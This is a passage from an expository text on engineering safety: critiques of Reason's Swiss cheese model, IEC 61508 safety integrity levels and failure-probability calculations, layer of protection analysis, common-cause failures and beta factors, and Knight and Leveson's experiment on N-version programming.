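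Hopkins is right about Reason's texts, but his answer on independence is weaker. He accepts that barriers often depend on one another, sometimes so completely that when one fails, the rest fail too, and says that this is not the model's fault. But the picture gives its users no reason to look for such dependence. Hopkins also calls Leveson's approach very similar to Reason's, which overlooks accidents like the one on the train. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that critics attack the 2000 picture and neglect the earlier versions, which is a good defence of Reason but a weaker one of the picture that most people use.

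### Dekker, Hollnagel and the problem of hindsight

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to the straight arrow through the slices. Dekker thinks it encourages people to improve each part of an organisation separately and neglect the whole. Hollnagel calls the model "complex linear". It includes managers' decisions as well as operators' errors, but the causes still combine along a line, and the remedy is stronger barriers. He prefers models in which causes and effects act on each other. For example, staff under pressure skip a check and nothing goes wrong, so their managers raise the production target, and the staff skip more checks.

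Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Reason's model covers the whole system, since it includes senior managers, and that a more complicated model is not necessarily more useful. They also suggest that some critics wanted to build reputations or sell consulting services, though they note that Reason and Wreathall also ran a consultancy. The critics' motives don't determine whether their objection is right. Reason wrote about safeguards that wear away during years without accidents, so his theory allows for the kind of process Hollnagel describes, but a diagram of a single arrow through fixed slices cannot show it.

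Dekker also distrusts working backwards from an accident to its causes. Investigators know how events turned out, so they may blame people for missing signs that only became clear later. Hopkins agrees that hindsight is unfair for assigning blame, but considers it an advantage for prevention because investigators only need to find changes that would have prevented the accident, rather than predict the future.

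That reply works for the accident under investigation, but it doesn't establish which changes will prevent the next one. Reason himself held that every organisation has latent conditions, so investigators who look for them will always find some. To learn which ones matter, they would also have to examine similar organisations that had no accident. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) complained that the model had led to a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions", even where the main cause might be an ordinary human error. Reason had already written in his 1997 book that attention might have shifted too far towards remote causes.

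### Explanation without prediction

Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model. Larouzee and Le Coze quote a 2006 report he wrote with Hollnagel and another colleague, in which he says he never intended it to be scientific in that sense. He cared more about whether people could use it, and by that standard it has done well. An engineer, a nurse and a regulator can discuss an accident using the same simple drawing, and the model has helped shift attention from the person who made the last mistake to the defences and the decisions behind them.

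The model cannot predict an accident or measure a risk. It doesn't specify how many slices a system has, how long a hole stays open or how likely two holes are to open together. Users also have to decide what counts as a slice. If two investigators divide the same hospital differently, the model gives them no way to tell which of them is right.

Reason had set a stricter test for his theory in 1990. He called the comparison with germs "far from being a workable theory" and wrote that it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. Researchers would need to find general signs of an organisation's health, comparable to blood pressure, and show that these were linked to accidents in many different systems. Reason worked on such indicators in Tripod, a research project that Shell funded from the late 1980s. But an engineer could not use even a reliable indicator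 of poor organisational health to work out how often a particular alarm will fail.

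## How does IEC 61508 put a number on a safety layer?

IEC 61508 gives engineers a way to set a limit on how often a safeguard may fail and to estimate its actual failure rate. The standard grew out of doubts about computers. Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic for emergency shutdowns from simple electromechanical relays. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists the objections that safety professionals raised when programmable controllers arrived. They knew relays well and could check them, while software was harder to check, easier to change, and could hide a fault until unusual conditions triggered it. IEC 61508 set out the conditions under which industry could rely on programmable equipment despite these objections.

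### What the standard covers

The standard deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A heat sensor that switches the motor off provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

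A safety function is one such response to one hazard. In the guide's main example, a hinged cover protects people from a rotating blade. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, a switch must cut the power and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. The engineer must also specify how certain this response must be, which the guide sets at SIL 2, the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels. Even a switch certified for use in SIL 2 functions cannot stop the blade by itself, so the requirement applies to the switch, circuit, motor and brake together.

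Component manufacturers use IEC 61508 directly, while many industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for refineries and chemical plants. According to the 2004 guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people damaging or interfering with the equipment. IEC 61511 now requires engineers to coordinate their work with a cybersecurity analysis, but the failure probabilities in both standards describe accidents rather than attacks.

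### From a hazard to a requirement

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. The table condenses them into eight steps. The figures for the tank come from Lundteigen.

| Step | What engineers do | Example: a pressurised tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Find out what could go wrong, and how often | The pressure exceeds the tank's design limit once in 5 years |
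| Tolerable risk | Establish how often people can accept this | Once in 10,000 years |
| Required risk reduction | Compare the two frequencies | 10,000 ÷ 5 = a factor of 2,000 |
| Allocation | Divide the reduction among safeguards | A factor of 100 from an automatic shutdown and 20 from a different kind of safeguard |
| Design | Write a detailed specification and build to it | Choose the sensor, the controller, the valve and the pressure that triggers them |
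| Verification and validation | Check the work of each phase, then test the whole installation | Calculate the failure probability and test the shutdown before start-up |
| Operation | Test, repair and record failures | Close the valve once a year to see if it works |
| Modification | Go back to the earliest phase that the change affects | Review the hazards again before raising the trigger pressure |

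For the hazard analysis, engineers often hold a workshop called a hazard and operability study. They go through the plant section by section, combining a property such as pressure or flow with a word such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For "more pressure", they ask what could raise the pressure in that section, what would happen then and which safeguards already exist.

Authorities, companies or society have to choose the tolerable risk, because engineers can't calculate it. Whoever chooses it accepts that some harm will occur, however rarely. The offshore oil and gas industry often uses a limit of once in 10,000 years for losing a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes.

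At the allocation step, the engineer could instead assign the whole 2,000-fold risk reduction to a single shutdown function, which would then have to meet SIL 3. With two safeguards, SIL 2 is enough for the shutdown function. This multiplication argument is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently.

One controller often carries out several safety functions. Unless these are sufficiently independent of each other, the whole system must meet the requirements for the most demanding one. Sharing equipment can therefore lead to stricter requirements under IEC 61508, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder only warned against it.

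### The four levels

The standard has two measures of failure, and the choice between them depends on how often a function has to act.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
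| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A low-demand function, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, is needed less than once a year on average. It may have been broken for months when an emergency comes, so the standard uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that the function does not work when needed. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD.

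A high-demand function acts more often, and a continuous one is part of normal operation, as in many railway signalling systems. If an operator lifts the cover over a blade several times a day, the next lift will expose a broken switch long before an annual test does. The equipment's failure rate is therefore more informative than its condition on an average day. At SIL 2, the rate of dangerous failures must be below 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about one in 114 years.

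Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. A function with a PFD above 0.1 does not qualify for any level, and engineers regard a PFD below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic. Some industries exclude even SIL 4 because they doubt that anyone can build and operate such a function. But many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, partly because a railway has few other systems that reduce the risk.

### The failure probability of one valve

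Suppose a valve must close when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It normally stands open, so if it seizes, nobody will know until someone tests it or the pressure gets too high. Let λ be the rate of these hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, treat the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the average fraction of the time between tests that the equipment is out of action.

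If λ is constant, the probability that the valve has failed by time t after a successful test is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

provided that λt is small. This probability rises in almost a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

The same result follows from the fact that a failure is equally likely at any moment between tests, and so stays hidden for half the interval on average.

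Let λ be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years, and let the plant test the valve once a year, which is every 8,760 hours. Then

PFD ≈ (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³.

The valve will fail to close on about one demand in 114, which is in the SIL 2 range. NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* points out that this kind of figure is normally an average over a probability that changes between tests. Just before its annual test, the valve's PFD is about 1.8 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 range. Testing every six months halves the average, and testing every two years doubles it. More frequent tests shorten the time that a failed valve goes unnoticed, but they don't make the valve itself more reliable.

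The formula ignores repair time, which makes little difference if a repair takes eight hours and a failure stays hidden for months. It also assumes that the test finds every fault, which matters much more. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from a cross-industry group, examines a valve test that includes opening and closing the valve but not checking it for leaks. Internal leakage accounts for 15% of the failures in the example, so the test detects only 85% of them. If the valve above has the same weakness and the plant overhauls it only every ten years, its PFD becomes

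2 × 10⁻⁶ × (0.85 × 4,380 + 0.15 × 43,800) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻².

Without the leak test, the same valve is in the SIL 1 range instead of the SIL 2 range.

A shutdown also needs a sensor and a controller, and it fails if any of the three parts fails. When the PFDs are small, the engineer can add them. In the 61508 Association's worked example, in which every part has at least one spare, the total is 1.29 × 10⁻³. The valves contribute about 81% of this and the controller less than 0.2%. The benefit of the spares depends on the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its spares.

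### Why a low PFD does not earn a SIL

The controller's very small contribution includes only random hardware failures. A mistake in its program is a systematic failure, so it would not change the calculated 1.29 × 10⁻³.

IEC (2022) explains in an overview of the standard that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. As systems became more complex, designers had to pay much more attention to systematic failures, and SILs were introduced for this reason. The overview cites a study of 34 control system incidents by the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The primary cause was specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, so the primary cause of nearly two-thirds of the failures was present before the system entered service. Later changes caused another 20%, and operation and maintenance 15%. The sample is small,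 and 44% is only about 15 incidents, but it shows that a random hardware failure rate can leave out much of what goes wrong.

A SIL therefore imposes three requirements. The PFD or hourly failure rate must be within the range for that level. The system must also meet architectural constraints, which can require redundant components whatever the calculated PFD, and have sufficient systematic capability, which depends on the methods engineers use to develop it.

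Lundteigen compares the architectural constraints to brake pads because they limit how far a designer can rely on the PFD calculation. Without them, a designer who used optimistic failure rates could justify a single component where the function needs two. Under the usual method, the number of spares depends on how well engineers understand the component and on its safe failure fraction. The safe failure fraction is the share of the component's failures that either put the system in a safe state or are dangerous but quickly detected by the equipment itself.

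In one of Lundteigen's examples, a shutdown function has to meet SIL 2. The valve is simple and fails in well-known ways, so a safe failure fraction of 62% is enough for it to be used alone. The pressure sensor has a higher fraction, 85%, but it is more complex and its failures are harder to predict, so the designer has to add a second sensor. Controllers also usually count as complex because nobody can be certain of every way their software might behave.

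A designer can sometimes avoid the spare by using records of how the same kind of component has performed in service. Lundteigen reports that exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours of operation in at least ten different applications. With 1,000 devices in use, that takes about 3.4 years. A new version of the hardware or software can invalidate the records, so the manufacturer may have to start again.

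Systematic capability depends on how developers work. IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, designing, programming and checking a system, and grades many of them by SIL. Some are mandatory, and others are "highly recommended", which means developers must explain why they have left one out. The standard highly recommends computer-aided checks for error-prone uses of a programming language at SIL 3 and 4, but makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. The manual for one ABB safety controller forbids loops in safety programs written in its text-based language, and allows a graphical language for step-by-step sequences only up to SIL 2. Independent assessors then examine samples of the work and interview the people who did it.

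These methods reduce the number of mistakes, but nobody can convert them into a reliable failure rate. Following every SIL 3 method does not show that a program will fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The standard grades the methods based on practical experience and judgment. A SIL for a programmable system therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgment about the quality of people's work.

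The valve with a PFD of 8.8 × 10⁻³ shows why all three parts matter. The sensor and controller can add only 1.2 × 10⁻³ before the whole function drops out of the SIL 2 range. If the valve's safe failure fraction is below 60%, the usual rules require a second valve. Even if the designer solves both problems, the function would not earn SIL 2 without evidence that the controller's program was developed using suitable methods.

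### Layer of protection analysis

Process plants often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to work out which safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, several companies had developed the method before a 1997 conference led to agreement on a book about it, published in 2001. Engineers now use LOPA together with IEC 61511.

A LOPA team estimates how often one possible cause of an accident occurs. The team then multiplies this frequency by the PFD of each layer that could stop the accident, and compares the result with the tolerable frequency. Engineers say a layer earns credit if they may include its PFD in this calculation. Otherwise they count the layer as 1, as if it always failed.

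Primatech, a company that trains engineers in process safety, lists three minimum conditions for credit:

- The layer must be effective, so it must be able to prevent the harm in this scenario. A relief valve may be large enough for a blocked outlet but too small for a runaway chemical reaction, so it can earn credit in one scenario and none in the other.
- It must be independent of the cause of the accident and of the other layers. If a power cut starts the accident, an alarm on the same power supply earns no credit.
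- It must be auditable, so someone must be able to check, for example from test records, that it works as well as the team assumes.

Analysts can easily misjudge whether safety layers are independent. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* warns that inexperienced teams often overlook common causes of failure and so accept risks that are too high. Even experienced analysts may miss some. Two layers may share a location or depend on the same people, and these connections are hard to remove.

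Suppose a blocked outlet could burst a tank. The outlet blocks once in ten years, and the plant already has an ordinary control system and a relief valve. The company accepts a burst from this cause at most once in two million years, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year.

| Step | Factor | Bursts per year if nothing else acts |
|---|---|---|
| The outlet blocks | 0.1 a year | 10⁻¹ |
| The control system fails to lower the pressure | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
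| The relief valve fails to open | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| A new shutdown function fails | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The existing layers leave one burst in 10,000 years, which is 200 times too many. The new function therefore needs a PFD of

(5 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻³,

which is in the SIL 2 range. But a specification that says only "SIL 2" would be too loose. The valve with a PFD of 8.8 × 10⁻³ is also in that range, but it would leave 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ bursts a year even if the sensor and controller never failed. Testing it every six months would bring its PFD down to 4.4 × 10⁻³, leaving just 0.6 × 10⁻³ for the rest of the function.

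A real tank may burst for several reasons, so the team repeats the calculation for each cause and adds the results. The team may credit a layer for some causes but not others. In Lundteigen's example, the existing layers reduced the expected frequency to one explosion in 833 years, but the company could accept at most one in 10,000 years. Adding a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.05 reduced this to one in 16,667 years. The function did much the same job as an existing mechanical relief valve but used different technology, which added some diversity.

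The final figures look more precise than they are. AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* describes the result of a basic LOPA as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the true values for the blocked outlet, the control system and the relief valve were each three times worse than the team assumed, the tank would burst 27 times as often, about once in 74,000 years instead of once in two million. Both rates are too low to check by watching the tank, so the team has to rely on the multiplication.

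### Why an ordinary control system earns little credit

The control system in this example is given a factor of only 0.1, even though it keeps the pressure normal every day and may well do so for years without a mistake. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of 10.

The limit matches the bottom of the SIL 1 range. A plant owner who claimed a PFD of 0.01 for the control system would be claiming the performance of a safety function without meeting the standard's requirements for architecture, development methods and assessment. The owner can claim more risk reduction from the control system than the limit allows, but then has to build and maintain it as a safety system.

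Control systems also cause accidents. If the outlet blocked because the control system wrongly closed a valve, the team can't assume that the same system will detect the rising pressure and correct it, so its factor becomes 1. The existing layers then leave 10⁻³ bursts a year instead of 10⁻⁴, and the new shutdown function needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times stricter than before and in the SIL 3 range.

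IEC 61511 also allows no more than two credits from ordinary control systems in one scenario, and these must meet its independence requirements. According to Kenexis, a hot-standby controller, which takes over if the main one fails, does not count as redundancy. If both controllers run the same program, they share its faults.

### Keeping the SIL after start-up

A SIL depends on assumptions about failure rates, tests and working conditions that may turn out to be wrong. The plant's staff therefore record each failure and classify it as safe, dangerous but detected, or dangerous and hidden. At regular intervals they recalculate λ for the hidden dangerous failures and use it to update the PFD. If the PFD is too high, they can test more often, but they should also consider replacing the equipment. If it is comfortably low, they may test less often. While a function is out of service for repair,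 the plant must protect people in some other way.

IEC 61511 also requires an independent assessment before start-up and at regular intervals during operation, for example every five years. A plant may run for 30 years, so its staff and equipment will change many times.

Before changing the safety system in any way, staff must look for reasons not to. This applies to new software, replacement sensors and longer intervals between tests. Even a small change can send them back to the original hazard analysis. If a new sensor has a different measuring range from the one that analysis assumed, engineers may have to revise the analysis before installing the sensor, even if the sensor itself works perfectly.

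## How much protection is lost when layers fail together?

In a layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the failure probabilities of separate layers, which gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. For two layers, one more number is enough to correct the result. This is the error correlation, φ, which measures how strongly the layers tend to miss the same cases. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

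P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently, and the rest of the formula is what dependence adds. The formula rearranges the definition of the correlation coefficient, so it is exact whatever makes the layers fail together.

If each layer misses 10% of cases, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

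| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of one layer's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (the lowest possible) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Better layers lose proportionally more protection when their failures are correlated. With φ = 0.4, two layers that each miss 1% of cases have a joint miss rate of 0.41%, about 41 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. For two layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is only 4.6 times the independent rate. When two layers have the same miss rate and φ is positive, adding the second can't reduce misses by more than a factor of 1/φ, which is 2.5 at φ = 0.4, however good the layers are.

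Two layers can have a low φ even when one of them adds no protection. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 10%, including all of that 1%. The second layer catches nothing that the first misses, yet φ is only about 0.3, because it can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal. Correlations between pairs also don't determine the joint miss rate of three layers. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and every pair has φ = 0.4, the share of cases that all three miss could be anywhere from 0 to 4.6%. To find the actual share, a tester has to count the cases that get through the whole stack.

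### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure needs a reason for one component to fail and a reason for others to fail with it. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, calls these the root cause and the coupling factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of sand in an oil pipe. The sand is the root cause because it wears out valves, and the coupling factor is that two similar valves sit in the same stretch of pipe.

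A coupling factor does no harm until a root cause appears, so it can go unnoticed for years, like Reason's latent conditions. Rausand suggests finding coupling factors by looking for similarities between components. They may share a design, software, location, maintenance crew or written procedure. For example, if one technician calibrates every level sensor on a tank, a single misunderstanding can make all of them wrong.

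The failures need not happen at the same moment. Damp air may ruin several gas detectors over a long period, and they protect nobody if the last one fails before someone has found and repaired the others. Repairs can also leave the root cause in place. Hauge and colleagues found that staff often replaced a failed detector with another of the same type without analysing the failure, or cleaned and lubricated a stuck valve without learning why it had stuck.

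Sometimes the shared cause is a piece of equipment. During a fire at one facility in the SINTEF study, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered them all. Staff had recently overhauled it, and air had probably remained in the lines. Ideally, engineers include a shared unit like this in the calculation as a separate component. They use the beta factor for the many shared causes they can't list individually.

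### The beta factor

A component with failure rate λ and beta factor β fails together with its redundant partners at rate βλ and alone at rate (1−β)λ.

The shutdown valve from the section on IEC 61508 had λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test and a PFD of 8.8 × 10⁻³. Suppose the plant adds an identical valve on the same pipe, so that closing either one stops the flow. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t after a test is about (λt)². Averaging this over the test interval T gives

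PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 = (0.0175)²/3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

This is already higher than 0.77 × 10⁻⁴, the square of one valve's PFD. The plant tests both valves on the same day, so both are least reliable just before the next test.

With a beta factor of 10%, the pair can fail through two separate failures or one shared one:

PFD ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ + 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Shared causes now account for 91% of the total. The second valve makes the shutdown about 9 times more reliable, but it would have made it 86 times more reliable if the valves failed independently. Adding a third valve would reduce the PFD only to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, because in the model a shared cause disables all three.

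That assumption is one of the model's weaknesses. Rausand points out that the model allows a component to fail alone or with all of its partners, but never with only some of them. Standards and handbooks therefore adjust β for larger groups. In the 61508 Association's worked example, a shutdown needs two of its three pressure sensors to agree. Any two sensor failures can defeat it, so the Association raises β from 10% to 15%, which increases the sensors' PFD from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴.

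Rausand also criticises how engineers use the model after an improvement. A filter that keeps sand away from both valves prevents some failures altogether. An engineer who lowers β but leaves λ unchanged is treating those failures as if they still happened, but to one valve at a time.

### Where the value of beta comes from

Few plants have enough shared failures to calculate their own beta factor. IEC 61508 instead provides a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) counts 37 questions in it. The questions cover eight subjects, including physical separation, diversity, procedures, training and control of the environment. One asks whether the signal cables of redundant channels follow separate routes along their whole length, and another whether different people maintain each channel at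 different times.

Each "yes" earns points, and the engineer looks up the total in a table to find β. A higher total gives a lower β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for controllers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves.

The method makes engineers think about shared causes, but the resulting number is weakly grounded. Govardhan Rao and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't explain how the points for each question were chosen. Hauge and colleagues note that an engineer can separate two components better and still get the same β, because it usually takes several improvements to reach the next value in the table. They also consider some questions hard to answer while a plant is still being designed. Many engineers avoid the checklist and, according to the 61508 Association, typically use the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. Exida's calculation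 software defaults to 10%.

SINTEF's field study suggests that even 10% may be too low. Researchers and plant staff reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. They looked for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand, and identified those in which similar components had failed from the same cause at about the same time. The table compares the resulting beta factors with those in a 2013 industry handbook.

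| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in shared events | β in the handbook | β suggested by the field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

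All seven field values are at least twice the handbook's, and all are above 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist can give for this equipment. For the pair of valves in the example, the handbook's 5% gives a PFD of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 range. The field value of 12% gives 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is only in the SIL 2 range.

The field values are uncertain too. Some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, while others had a great many. The result also depends on how the analyst counts. The level sensors had 54 hidden failures, 13 of them in three shared events that affected nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as two failures, as if the sensors worked in pairs, gives 13%. A third method, which estimates how likely a failed sensor's neighbour is to have failed with it, gives 18%.

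Hauge and colleagues also counted simultaneous failures of similar components that belonged to different safety functions, which can make β too high for any one function. Even so, their estimates are better evidence than the petroleum industry's earlier figures, which came mostly from expert judgment and nuclear plants. They indicate that many calculations for redundant equipment have been too optimistic.

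### Why separately written programs fail together

A second copy of a program has the same faults as the first, so computer scientists in the 1970s proposed N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Many supporters expected the programs to fail independently because they were written independently.

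Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written independently can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that confuses one team is likely to confuse another. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and two teams write their programs independently.

| Type of input | Share of inputs | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
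|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.05² = 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 0.55² = 30.25% |
| All inputs | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Within each row, the programs fail independently. Over all inputs, each fails 10% of the time, but both fail together 3.25% of the time (φ = 0.25), compared with the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. More than 90% of the joint failures happen on the hard inputs. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

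In general, let θ(x) be the probability that a program written in this way fails on input x. One program fails with probability E[θ], the average over all inputs, and two programs fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Keeping the teams apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but the harder inputs are still harder for both.

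The same reasoning applies to hardware. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood explains that when the failure probability of redundant components varies with operating conditions, they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, two unconnected pumps may both be more likely to fail on a hot day.

The result changes if the teams have to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this case. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, two programs fail together with probability

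E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, which means that inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the programs in the table use method A. A program using method B fails on 11% of the inputs that A finds easy and on 1% of those that A finds hard. It also fails on 10% of all inputs, but the two programs fail together on only

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055, or 0.55%.

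This is better than the 1% that independence would give. A designer can't assume this result just because two methods look different, since both may still tend to fail on the same inputs. The model supports choosing a second method that is strong where the existing one is weak, and the designer needs test results to find those weaknesses.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working alone from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

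Students received 15 sets of test data with the correct answers. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same one million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

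Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding made the answer wrong in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of the points could be 180° as well as 0°. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the shared faults, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. The students worked at two universities, but this didn't prevent shared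 faults, since all those examined in the initial analysis involved programs from both.

### Objections and replies

Several supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, rejected the result. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics called the programming casual and said 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that students had also tested their own programs, and that the average failure rate of 0.07% was much lower than the rates published from the UCLA experiments. A later study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. One plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

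The critics also cited a UCLA experiment in which six teams used six programming languages. Before acceptance, the researchers removed 82 faults and found only one identical pair among them. But different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, which defeats a voting system. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programs little room to differ.

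The best answer to the criticism came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also showed that the programs did not fail independently.

This shows that these programs didn't fail independently, but using several versions still helped. Knight and Leveson calculated that an average system of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single version, which failed on 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, the three-version figure would have been about 0.0001%, so an engineer who relied on the multiplication argument would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

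Knight and Leveson's conclusion is limited to one problem and to programs of a few hundred lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Nobody has shown that professionals would make fewer shared mistakes, and the group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Cost long restricted N-version programming to a few safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they share an author, a coupling factor that was absent when Knight and Leveson's students each wrote their own.

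### What engineers can do about shared causes

Engineers can remove a root cause or weaken the coupling between components. A sand filter, for example, protects every valve downstream. But engineers can't stop snow or sea spray, so they often have to weaken the coupling instead.

| Remedy | What it can remove or reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, such as different rooms and cable routes | Local hazards that would reach both components, such as a fire or a leak | Shared designs, software and specifications, and hazards that affect the whole site |
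| Diversity, such as different measuring principles or programming methods | Faults that belong to one design, manufacturer or method | Errors in the shared specification, and conditions that are hard for both |
| Staggered testing, with components tested at different times | Time during which both components have failed unnoticed, and mistakes made on both in one visit | Faults that the test can't detect, and errors in a shared procedure |

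Separation is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can see whether two cables share a duct. According to Hauge and colleagues, diversity may lead to more mistakes, because technicians work on each type of device less often when a plant has more types. They think diversity is most useful where one measuring principle has a known weakness. Some level sensors, for example, become inaccurate when the density of the liquid changes, so it makes sense to pair them with a sensor that works differently. Diversity helps less with valves and pressure sensors, which behave more consistently.

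Diverse programs can also detect a fault instead of outvoting it. Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. This works well when stopping is safe. It still fails if both programs make the same mistake, because their results then match. They may do so if the specification is wrong.

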